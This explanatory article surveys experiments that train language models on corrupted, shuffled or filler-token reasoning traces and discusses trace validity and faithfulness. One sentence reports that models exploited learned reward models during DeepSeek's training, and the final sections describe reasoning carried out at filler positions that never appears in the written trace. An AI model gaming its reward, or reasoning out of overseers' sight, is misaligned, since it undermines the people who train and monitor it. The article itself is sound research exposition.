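# Training language models on corrupted or meaningless reasoning traces

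## What a reasoning trace is and how researchers corrupt one

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a problem and its final answer. It may be two lines of arithmetic for a simple word problem, or thousands of words, including false starts, for a competition problem. Developers train models to write traces because models that write them usually answer more problems correctly. The natural explanation is that the model works out the problem as it writes the trace, and that it learned how from good examples. Researchers have tested this explanation by damaging the traces in the training data, training a model on them and counting how many problems it still gets right.

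A model trained on corrupted traces often still solves most problems. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find paths through mazes, giving it the correct path for each training maze but a search record from a different maze. It solved 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on the right records and 10.0% for one trained on paths alone. Other kinds of corruption are much more harmful, and in some experiments accuracy falls to its level before training or close to zero. The results depend heavily on what the researchers corrupted and what they compared the resulting model with.

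### How a model learns to write traces

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step, the network processes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Training by next-token prediction adjusts the network's weights so that, at each point in an existing text, the token that comes next gets a higher probability.

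Supervised fine-tuning is the same exercise on a smaller set of chosen examples, starting from a model that already exists. Suppose each example consists of a problem x, a trace z with tokens z₁, z₂ and so on, and an answer a with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on. Training then tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = − Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | x, z₁ … zᵢ₋₁) − Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | x, z, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

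A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss is calculated the same way whether a line in the trace is true or false, so the model learns to reproduce both. If a trace has 2,000 tokens and the answer has five, almost all of the terms in the loss come from the trace.

The answer terms are conditioned on the trace, so the model learns to predict the answer given the problem and the training trace. At test time, the model must write its own trace and predict the answer given that one. A model trained on corrupted traces will therefore write corrupted traces before answering.

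The traces in these training sets usually come from another model. Training a student model on a teacher model's text is called distillation, and it can work with little data. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The student's score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Li and colleagues suspect that with so few examples, the student learns a pattern of reasoning more than it learns mathematics. If so, researchers can damage the features of the traces one at a time to find out which ones carry the pattern.

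Reinforcement learning can train a model without written examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how that model's forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned almost entirely from whether its answers were correct. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A program checked the final answers and rewarded correct ones, with a second reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Each attempt's "advantage" was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts are right and all are properly formatted, each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes wrong attempts less likely and right attempts more likely, including all their reasoning, so a mistaken step in a right attempt is reinforced as much as a sound one.

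This is outcome reward, as opposed to process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models of either kind on reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them, and R1-Zero still improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. In addition to outcome reward, the finished DeepSeek-R1 was trained with rounds of supervised fine-tuning and a reward for keeping the trace in one language, which depends on the trace's wording but not its correctness. Because outcome reward doesn't check the steps, it tolerates invalid traces as long as the final answer is correct. Valmeekam and colleagues present their mismatched maze records as a deliberate step further in this direction.

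### Two ways a trace could help

Suppose a language model is given this problem: *A pack holds 12 pens. Mia buys 4 packs and gives away 9 pens. How many pens does she have left?* The model might write "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 9 = 39." before giving the answer, 39. Why should writing these steps help it answer correctly?

Each run of the network, called a pass, goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can compute in sequence. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. The person may add one word to the board before each loss, so anything they will need later has to be written there.

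On the *content account*, traces help because their tokens supply facts and intermediate values that later passes use. Once 48 is written, the model only has a subtraction left to do. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) takes its title from the idea that a token holds a value the way a variable does in a program.

On the *extra-computation account*, traces help because they are long. Each additional token brings another pass through the network, which produces internal activations, called hidden states, that later tokens can use. Even if the token is just a dot, its hidden states depend on the preceding problem, so they can hold partial work on it, as Pfau, Merrill and Bowman argue in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024).

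However, dots help a model less than numbers do. When the model writes a number, that number goes back into the network's first layer and can start a new round of calculation, so a chain of steps can grow as long as the problem requires. A dot carries no result back, so it lets the model do more calculation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. Levy and colleagues therefore describe the capacity that a token adds, whatever its content, as slight and fixed.

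Both accounts can be true of the same model. Researchers can distinguish between them by removing a trace's content while keeping its length, as several of the corruptions do.

### Accuracy, validity and faithfulness

*Answer accuracy* is the share of problems whose final answer is correct, regardless of the trace. *Trace validity* is whether the trace is a correct derivation for the problem it accompanies. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of the domain and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. If the model writes "4 × 12 = 46. 46 − 9 = 39." and answers 39, the trace is invalid, but the answer is right because the two errors cancel.

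Whether a trace counts as valid depends on the check used. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that verifies each step's inputs and arithmetic, but not whether the step uses the right operation, such as addition rather than multiplication. A trace can therefore pass this check and still end in a wrong answer.

A trace is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. Reading the trace cannot settle this, but Nwadike and colleagues suggest a simple test: change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes with it. Suppose we replace 48 with 58 in the pens trace and let the model continue. If it now answers 49, it was using the written number. If it still answers 39, it was getting the answer from the question, and its original trace, though valid, had little to do with the answer. An invalid trace can also be faithful.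 If a model writes "4 × 12 = 58", subtracts 9 from 58 and answers 49, the answer is wrong, but the trace did produce it.

These distinctions limit what a corruption experiment can show. If a model writes only invalid traces and still answers well, valid traces are not necessary for accuracy on those problems. That result does not show whether the invalid traces influenced the answers, and Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure this.

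### The kinds of corruption

The table applies the main corruptions to the pens problem, roughly in order of how much information about the problem survives.

| Corruption | Trace in the training data | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean trace) | 4 packs of 12 is 4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 9 = 39. | Everything |
| Wrong-answer trace | 4 packs of 12 is 4 × 12 = 48. 48 + 9 = 57. | A real attempt at this problem, often with many correct steps |
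| Shuffled steps | 48 − 9 = 39. 4 packs of 12 is 4 × 12 = 48. | Every step intact, but not their order |
| Altered digits | 4 packs of 72 is 4 × 15 = 40. 98 − 9 = 31. | Wording, operations and order, with some of the numbers |
| Shuffled tokens | = 9 of 48 . is 12 × − 4 39 packs 4 = 12 . 48 | Every word and number, but nothing of how they connect |
| Swapped trace | 3 hours at 60 km an hour is 3 × 60 = 180. 180 + 25 = 205. | Nothing about pens; the general form of a solution |
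| Filler tokens | . . . . . . . . . . . . | Nothing but length |

Li and colleagues used wrong-answer traces, altered digits and shuffled steps. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, shuffled tokens and also masked a growing share of them. Wrong-answer traces differ from the others because they are a model's unedited, failed attempts to solve a problem, so the student also learns to give a wrong answer.

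Corruptions can only partly be ranked by how much they destroy. Shuffling tokens destroys everything that shuffling steps does and more, so the word "shuffled" is of little use unless it's clear what was shuffled. Altering digits and shuffling tokens are harder to rank, because the first loses values and keeps the order while the second does the reverse, and a small amount of either preserves more than a large amount of the other. The ranking also doesn't predict how much a corruption harms accuracy. Reordering all the steps reduced the accuracy of Li and colleagues' model more than altering half the digits did, even though reordering keeps every number.

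The bottom two rows differ from the others because a swapped trace drawn at random, or a fixed row of dots, is statistically independent of the problem beside it. Neither helps predict the answer, so the answer terms in the loss can shrink only if the model gets the answer from the problem itself. High accuracy after training on either one therefore cannot come from problem-specific content in the traces, whereas after training on altered digits or shuffled tokens it might. Some versions of these two corruptions do still carry information about the problem. Puduppully and colleagues made one set of swapped traces in which the borrowed trace has as many operations as the correct one would, so the model can infer how long the solution is. It can infer the same from a row of dots cut to the length of the missing calculation.

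The meaning of "fifty per cent corrupted" varies between papers. Li and colleagues use it for half the digits in every trace, and Puduppully and colleagues for half the sentences. Valmeekam and colleagues instead varied the share of training examples that carry a swapped trace, leaving the rest clean. A model trained on such a mixture may learn to write both kinds of trace.

### The share of gain retained

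Reports of these experiments tend to compare the damaged model with the clean one, and a small gap sounds impressive. Li and colleagues' abstract, for instance, describes a model trained on wrong-answer traces as "only 3.2%" less accurate. A gap of that size means little until one knows how much the clean traces achieved in the first place. A better measure is

share of gain retained = (accuracy after corrupted traces − baseline) ÷ (accuracy after clean traces − baseline)

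where the baseline is a model that has had no traces to learn from.

Suppose a model scores 73% after training on clean traces and 70% after training on corrupted ones, a difference of only 3 points. If the baseline is 20%, the corrupted traces preserved 50 of the 53 points gained, or 94%. If the baseline is 67%, they preserved 3 of 6 points, or half. If the baseline is 71%, the share is negative, and the model would have done better with no traces than with corrupted ones. Puduppully and colleagues found such a case. On problems like those in its training set, their model did worse with swapped traces than a model trained to give only the answer.

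Studies use two baselines. Li and colleagues compare with the original model before any fine-tuning. This attributes the whole effect of fine-tuning to the traces, including whatever the student would have learned from the answers alone. Valmeekam and colleagues compare with a model trained on the same problems and answers without traces, which isolates the effect of the traces better. This is also the only sensible baseline for models trained from scratch, since they can't do anything before training. Small tests also make these comparisons noisy. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a single problem moves the score by 3.3 points, and a ratio of two score differences can vary widely.

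### Invalid examples in prompts

Even before the training experiments, researchers suspected that valid reasoning might not matter much. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) prompted a GPT-3-family model with a few worked examples whose reasoning they had rewritten to make no logical sense. The model scored 39.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 48.5% with valid examples and 15.4% with examples that showed no reasoning. The invalid examples therefore produced 81% of the score that valid ones did, and 73% of the gain over examples without reasoning. Critics objected that the tasks were few and easy, but in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) got a similar result from OpenAI's Codex model on 23 harder tasks.

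But prompting, unlike training, does not change a model's weights. Wang and colleagues found that when prompted with nonsensical examples, their model still wrote sound reasoning in almost every case where it got the answer right. They concluded that the examples mainly show the model what form its output should take, and that it had already learned to reason in earlier training. Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples would lower the loss by changing the weights to make the nonsense more likely.

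## Scrambled explanations placed before or after the answer

In 2024, Wadhwa and colleagues ran the first careful training experiment of this kind, fine-tuning models on short explanations with their tokens shuffled. Accuracy on one dataset fell from around 70% to between 19% and 35% when the shuffled explanations came before the answer, but accuracy fell by at most about 1.5 points when they came after it.

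### Teacher, students and layouts

The teacher was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model. It received each training question with the correct option and wrote an average of 36 tokens explaining why that option was right. The students were Microsoft's Phi-1.5, Google's Gemma-2B and the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, each with one to three billion parameters.

All three datasets are multiple-choice. CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five options, and OpenBookQA has elementary science questions with four. In QuaRel, the student compares physical quantities, such as the friction of two surfaces, and chooses between two options.

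In the explanation-first layout, the training text contains the question, then the explanation, then the letter of the correct option. In the answer-first layout, the letter comes between the question and the explanation. A third group of students, the no-trace baseline, was trained on only questions and letters.

One QuaRel question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster. The table shows the first half of the teacher's explanation and two corrupted versions of it. Each □ is a mask token, a placeholder with no meaning.

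| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds |
| Shuffled tokens | nerds than strength more have typically bodybuilders because B is answer The |
| Half the tokens masked | The □ is B □ bodybuilders typically □ more □ than nerds |

The second version, which Wadhwa and colleagues call shuffled, is almost exactly the sentence in reverse. If their other scrambles are similar, most words stayed next to the same words as in the original, and the corruption was milder than random shuffling would be.

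### What shuffling did in each layout

The table gives answer accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset (score from guessing) | Student | Answers alone | Explanation first, intact | Explanation first, shuffled tokens | Answer first, intact | Answer first, shuffled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (20) | GPT-2 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 34.6 | 70.9 | 69.6 |
| | Phi-1.5 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 19.4 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
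| | Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 70.6 | 25.8 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| OpenBookQA (25) | GPT-2 | 60.2 | 69.7 | 41.6 | 70.3 | 70.2 |
| | Phi-1.5 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 38.8 | 72.5 | 69.5 |
| | Gemma-2B | 58.2 | 65.9 | 35.2 | 68.9 | 67.3 |
| QuaRel (50) | GPT-2 | 59.1 | 66.3 | 32.9 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| | Phi-1.5 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 45.3 | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| | Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.9 | 20.5 | 78.2 | 76.5 |

Intact explanations improved scores whether they came before or after the answer, and the improvement was larger after the answer in all nine comparisons. Shuffling the explanations placed after the answer lowered scores by 0.1 to 3 points, leaving 63% to 99% of the gain. Gemma-2B lost about a third of its gain on both CommonsenseQA and QuaRel, though this was a small drop in points because the whole gain was under 5 points. The test sets hold 500 to 1,140 questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of 1.4 to 2 points.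 The direction of the results across the nine comparisons is therefore better evidence than any one small gap.

Every student trained on shuffled explanations before the answer did worse than when trained on answers alone. On QuaRel, all three scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Gemma-2B scored 20.5%, which would require systematically choosing the wrong option if it always named one of the two. More likely, many of its outputs contained no usable answer. Wadhwa and colleagues similarly found that students trained on heavily masked explanations often wrote mask tokens until they hit the length limit. The low scores therefore probably reflect both wrong and missing answers, in proportions that can't be determined from the accuracy scores.

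### Why position matters

In the answer-first layout, the training loss for a question x, answer a and explanation z becomes:

L = − Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | x, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁) − Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | x, a, z₁ … zᵢ₋₁)

When the explanation comes after the answer, the student learns to predict the answer without conditioning on the explanation. At test time, it writes the answer letter from the question alone, and the user can stop it there. Any advantage over training on answers alone must therefore come through the weights, which also change as the student learns to predict the explanation.

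A trace placed before the answer is both a training signal and an input to the answer, while one placed after the answer is only a training signal. A student trained on scrambled traces placed before the answer must write its own scrambled trace and then answer from it. If the traces come after the answer, the student doesn't have to write one before answering.

Models seem to find it harder to write a scrambled explanation than to read one. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) gave newer models explanations to read, with no further training. In one configuration, accuracy was 49.9% without an explanation, 84.2% with an intact one and 69.6% with one whose words were shuffled, so the shuffled text kept 57% of the gain. Accuracy rose to 78.3% when they shuffled blocks of three words and kept the order within each block. A scrambled version of a good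 explanation therefore still holds a lot of usable information. Wadhwa and colleagues' students, however, had to produce the words themselves at test time, in an order that training had made hard to predict.

The explanation-first layout is also a weaker test of reasoning than it looks. The worked examples in the teacher's prompt all open with "The answer is" and a letter, and so does the pitcher explanation. A student that imitates this commits to an option at the fourth word, before giving any reason, and the label at the end only repeats that choice. Shuffling the words moves the letter to an unpredictable position, which may partly explain why shuffling did so much damage.

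Some evidence from GPT-2's intermediate layers fits the idea that explanations after the answer change how the network handles the question. Wadhwa and colleagues used a tuned lens, a tool that estimates what a network would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer, on questions that all three versions of the student got right. By layer 32 of 48, the answer-first student gave the correct letter a probability above 0.6 in 80% of those cases. The explanation-first student reached that level at layer 39, and the student trained on answers alone reached it at layer 44.

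### How many of the words are needed

Shuffling keeps all the words, so Wadhwa and colleagues also masked between 10% and 90% of the tokens at random, leaving the rest in place. Masking up to about 20% did little harm in either layout. With the explanation first, accuracy then dropped quickly, and at 60% the students did worse than those trained on answers alone. With the answer first, the explanations still helped somewhat until more than 60% of the tokens were masked, after which accuracy settled at the level of training on answers alone.

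Random masking removes important and unimportant words alike. To find the important ones, Wadhwa and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a GPT-2 student trained with explanations before the answers. This method moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the model's output for the answer responds to each token. They kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens of each explanation and placed them after the answer. For the pitcher question, these were "B because body builders more strength translate throw baseball faster".

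The selected tokens did as well as full explanations. They scored higher in seven of the nine comparisons and less than a point lower in the other two, and shuffling them changed accuracy by less than a point. This shows that about 40% of the tokens in an average explanation are enough if they are the right ones. Fewer might also be enough, since 15 tokens was the only number tested.

Two other ways of choosing words worked less well. On QuaRel, paid annotators marked up to 15 words they considered necessary for the answer. Training on those words kept 67% of the full explanation's gain for GPT-2, 36% for Phi-1.5 and 29% for Gemma-2B. Replacing the explanation with the 15 words that an older word-similarity model rated closest in meaning to the correct option gave roughly the same accuracy as training on answers alone. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the useful tokens are those that connect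 the question to its answer.

### What a student learns from text after the answer

Wadhwa and colleagues say they have not fully explained why such text helps. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, found the same advantage for answer-first training on most of 12 tasks and proposed that the explanation acts as an "error amplifier". In their account, a student model that favours a wrong answer also favours explanations supporting that answer. The training text supports the right answer, so the loss is higher and training concentrates on questions that are hard for the student. They observed a growing gap in loss between questions the student got right and wrong. But during training the correct answer precedes the explanation, so the student never continues from its own mistake. The gap could also arise because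 explanations are harder to predict for questions the student handles poorly.

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) tested why training on explanations placed after the answer improves accuracy. They trained a model with 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe and then give a one-sentence reason. Training on labels alone produced 78.7% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, and adding the right reasons raised this to 82.7%. Adding the same fixed sentence after every label produced 78.2%, so the extra length alone did not help. Reasons swapped in from other prompts kept 42% of the gain when drawn at random and 60% when drawn from prompts with the same label. Part of the 4-point gain may be an artefact of the learning rate, because the labels-only model scored 1.7 points higher when retrained at a lower one.

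The fixed sentence contrasts with another test by Wadhwa and colleagues, who put a run of identical empty tokens before the label. GPT-2 did better than when trained on answers alone, but never as well as when trained with explanations. Empty tokens before an answer give the network extra passes to work on it, while tokens after the answer come too late to do so.

In a stricter test, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026, *Post-Reasoning*) left the answer out of the loss. They trained ten open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters to predict only the justification, given the problem and its correct answer. In 73% of the combinations of model and benchmark, the trained models answered more accurately than the original models prompted to answer first and justify afterwards. Since the loss did not reward the answer, learning to justify answers must have changed how the models produced them. The gains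 were mostly small, and the models still did poorly on hard problems. The best trained model answered 27.7% of problems correctly on AMC 12, an American high-school mathematics competition.

### Small students and short explanations

Other studies also find that answer-first training works better on tasks where the model picks a label, but unlike Wadhwa and colleagues, they find that an intact explanation before the answer lowers performance. On CommonsenseQA, Chen and colleagues' version of GPT-2 scored 52.7% after training on answers alone, 56.4% with explanations after the answer and 35.0% with explanations before it. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports that a small video-language model improved with explanations after the answer and got worse with explanations before it. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) measures how well models rank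 patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models scored 0.734 when trained on labels alone and 0.604 when trained with a free-form explanation before the label. Evidently, a small student model's own explanation can lead it to a wrong answer even when its training examples were sound.

A model can do fairly well on all of these tasks without writing out any reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues' student models scored between 57% and 77% after training on answers alone, and the best explanations added at most 16 points. Their experiment therefore cannot show what happens when the answer depends on a long calculation.

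Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment also cannot show whether the way the teacher wrote the explanations matters. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was given the correct option and only had to justify it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its own traces, keeping only those that reached the correct answer. The model scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after training on traces it wrote without seeing the answers, and 78.9% after training on traces it wrote to reach answers it had been shown. The gap grew to 27 points on harder competition problems. There was no penalty on multiple-choice questions, so Wadhwa and colleagues' multiple-choice datasets could not have exposed the problem.

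Most research on long traces no longer compares placing the trace before and after the answer, since on hard mathematics the model needs the trace before it can answer. Researchers instead test how much they can corrupt a trace placed before the answer without lowering accuracy, and the results are less uniform than the collapse in 2024. Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the tokens in 10% of trace sentences with almost no loss of accuracy on synthetic word problems, but heavier shuffling lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on traces with all their steps shuffled. It averaged 56.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, only about two points above its 54.2% average before fine-tuning.

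## Dots and other empty tokens in place of reasoning

A row of dots gives a model extra token positions to compute in but, unlike a scrambled explanation, none of the words of the original. Small models have learned to use these positions on problems designed for the purpose, and some recent large models perform better with them without special training. The gains depend heavily on the task, and there is a mathematical reason why dots cannot replace a long written derivation.

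### How a dot can carry a calculation

Current language models are transformers, which keep a separate hidden state for each token and update it layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention copies information from earlier positions into the current one. In the lower layers, attention copies parts of the problem into a dot's hidden state. Higher layers combine those parts, and attention can then copy the result to later positions, including the one that predicts the answer. Each dot has its own position in the sequence, so the network can do a different computation at each one.

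Dots add parallel work but no sequential steps because the model's layers run in order. In layer 10, for example, a position can use only what other positions had computed by layer 9. Results therefore move up at least one layer each time they pass from one position to another, so the number of layers limits how many of these steps can follow one another. If the model writes out an intermediate number, it avoids this limit because the number is fed back in at the first layer.

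### A problem that suits dots

Pfau and colleagues trained models on 3SUM. The model gets a list of multi-digit items and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every digit position. The sums are modulo 10, so 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 counts as zero. For example, the list might be A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. One method is to add each pair and look for a third item that brings the total to zero.

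| Pair | Sum | Third item needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 70 | 30 | No |
| A + C | 27 | 83 | No |
| A + D | 18 | 92 | No |
| B + C | 97 | 13 | Yes, D |
| B + D | 88 | 22 | Yes, C |
| C + D | 35 | 75 | Yes, B |

The three matches are all the same triple, B, C and D, so the answer is "true". No row of the table depends on any other, so six dots could compute all the rows in parallel. In one layer, each dot's hidden state adds its two items. In the next, it searches the list for the third item that would complete the triple. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found a match.

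The model had four layers and 34 million parameters, and it learned from 10 million examples. Half had a written trace listing the pair sums, and the other half had dots instead. When tested with dots on lists of 12 items, the model scored 100%. A model trained and tested with nothing between problem and answer scored 66%, close to guessing, even though it made five times as many passes through the data. On lists of six items, dots were unnecessary.

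Pfau and colleagues tested whether the dots held useful computation by freezing a trained model and retraining only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. On lists of 14 items, accuracy reached 98% with about 60% of the original 184 dots. Fourteen items make 91 pairs, so an efficient method would need only about half of the dots.

In their other task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts the pairs that add up to zero. Every digit has been shifted by an amount given only in the problem's last token, so the model can't do the sums while it reads the list. Accuracy was 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 95.1% with written traces and 93.6% with filler, so filler produced 91% of the gain that written traces did. These figures are the best of five runs. The filler alternated dots with copies of the input, so it was not as empty as the dots in 3SUM.

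The written traces in the 3SUM training data were essential. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 items, no better than without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried mixing the dots with a different kind of trace, which adds the first digits of three items and goes on to the second digits only if the first come to zero. This is closer to how a person would search, but each step depends on the result of the one before. In eight of nine runs with this mixture, dots did not improve accuracy, and the ninth model barely needed them. The models learned to use dots only when the training data also spelled out, pair by pair, a calculation that the models could do in parallel using dots.

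Another approach introduces empty tokens much earlier in training. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) describes work in which Goyal and colleagues pre-trained a model to use up to 50 "pause" tokens before responding, and the model improved on benchmarks including CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. Adding pause tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

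### What dots cannot add

Computer scientists use a class called TC0 to describe the problems that suit dots. A problem is in TC0 if a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve it, however long the input gets. The circuit can get wider as the input gets longer, but no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Its gates can compute AND, OR and NOT, or take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, is in TC0. Theorists believe that some other problems are not, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

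A transformer without a written trace can only solve problems in TC0. Pfau and colleagues pointed out that adding dots does not change this, but left open whether dots let it solve every problem in the class. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that dots do, for a slightly idealised transformer. In their construction, each blank token tests one combination of values, much like a row of the 3SUM table. Testing a statement about k positions in an input of length n takes about nᵏ blanks, so a statement about three positions in a 1,000-token input could take a billion.

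London and Kanade reached the same class with a different construction, in which each pause token represents a gate or wire of the circuit and two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. They also trained two-layer transformers on parity, which the models learned with pause tokens and apparently could not learn without them. Written traces are more powerful than empty tokens, because with enough written steps a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including finding paths in graphs. A model can also gain depth without writing anything by running the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes empty tokens and repeated layers as complementary, since the tokens widen the workspace and the repetition adds sequential steps.

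These theorems concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, and people disagree about what they imply for real models. Brendan Long's post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* (2025) argues that the dot experiments are evidence against long hidden reasoning, because dots help only with work that can be done in parallel. Replies to the post object that extra tokens can allow some additional sequential steps, with the number of steps growing as the logarithm of the number of tokens.

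To illustrate that objection, suppose a calculation has three steps and each gives a single digit. There are 1,000 possible lists of three results, and a model could use each of 1,000 dots to test one list. It could run all the tests at once, because each list already contains a guess for every intermediate result. The one list that passes all three checks gives the answer. However, four steps would take 10,000 dots and ten steps would take ten billion, whereas a written trace needs only a few more tokens for each step.

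### Large models that gain without training

Early tests on commercial models found almost no benefit from filler tokens. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, saw none in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, but GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose fairly smoothly with the number of filler tokens. Lanham et al. (2023) found no gain when they replaced a model's written reasoning with dots.

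In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported that newer models do benefit from empty tokens. When it had to answer immediately, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems. It solved 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as numbers. So did repeating the problem, although the repeated text is meaningful.

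Two papers from July 2026 extended these measurements. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models 1,000 nested arithmetic problems with five to seven operations and 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt included ten solved examples, and the filler was counting from 1 to 100. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ten of the models. It leaves out three whose providers did not let the researchers insert the filler themselves, which may have biased the results.

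| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
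| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Only the three closed models from Anthropic and Google gained on arithmetic, but on multiplication most of the open models did too. A score near 50% on 1,000 problems has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so many of the small differences are probably noise. One of the three omitted models, GPT-5.5, scored 99.8% on arithmetic with neither filler nor written reasoning, so filler could hardly have raised its score.

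Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task defines several variables and asks for a value that depends on a chain of them. For example, it might set bec to 50 and cad to 2 × bec − 21, then ask for 2 × cad − 29, so the model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36% on a slightly easier version. On questions that require recalling a fact and adding a number to it, such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93", filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%.

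Dots can still help with the chain of variables, even though its steps are sequential, because the whole chain fits within a single pass. It has only four steps, and DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers. The model already got nearly a third of these problems right without filler.

### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues also traced the calculation inside the models, first by measuring attention in DeepSeek V3. Without filler, the answer position directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question in one middle layer. With filler, this fell to 3–4%, while 13–18% went to the filler, and the filler positions attended to the question. Filler placed before the question did not help. This is expected if the model uses filler to work on the question, because a position cannot attend to text that comes after it.

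They then used a logit lens, which, like the tuned lens Wadhwa and colleagues used, converts hidden states into the tokens they most resemble. When the task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers were usually still detectable but the sum was missing.

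A value can be detectable in a hidden state without affecting the answer, so Brauer and colleagues tested for an effect by transplanting hidden states between problems. For example, one question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128) and another for Kierkegaard's age at death plus 93 (135). They ran the model on both, replaced the stored states at the second question's dots with those from the first, and had the model answer the second question. Over 500 such pairs with 100 dots each, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of likely tokens. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

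The same operation on the variable problems raised the rank of the other problem's answer from 236th to 15th, but the model gave that answer only 6% of the time. More often, the transplant changed the answer to some other wrong number. The states at the dots therefore influence the answer but do not fully determine it, and the model can still attend to the question directly at the answer position.

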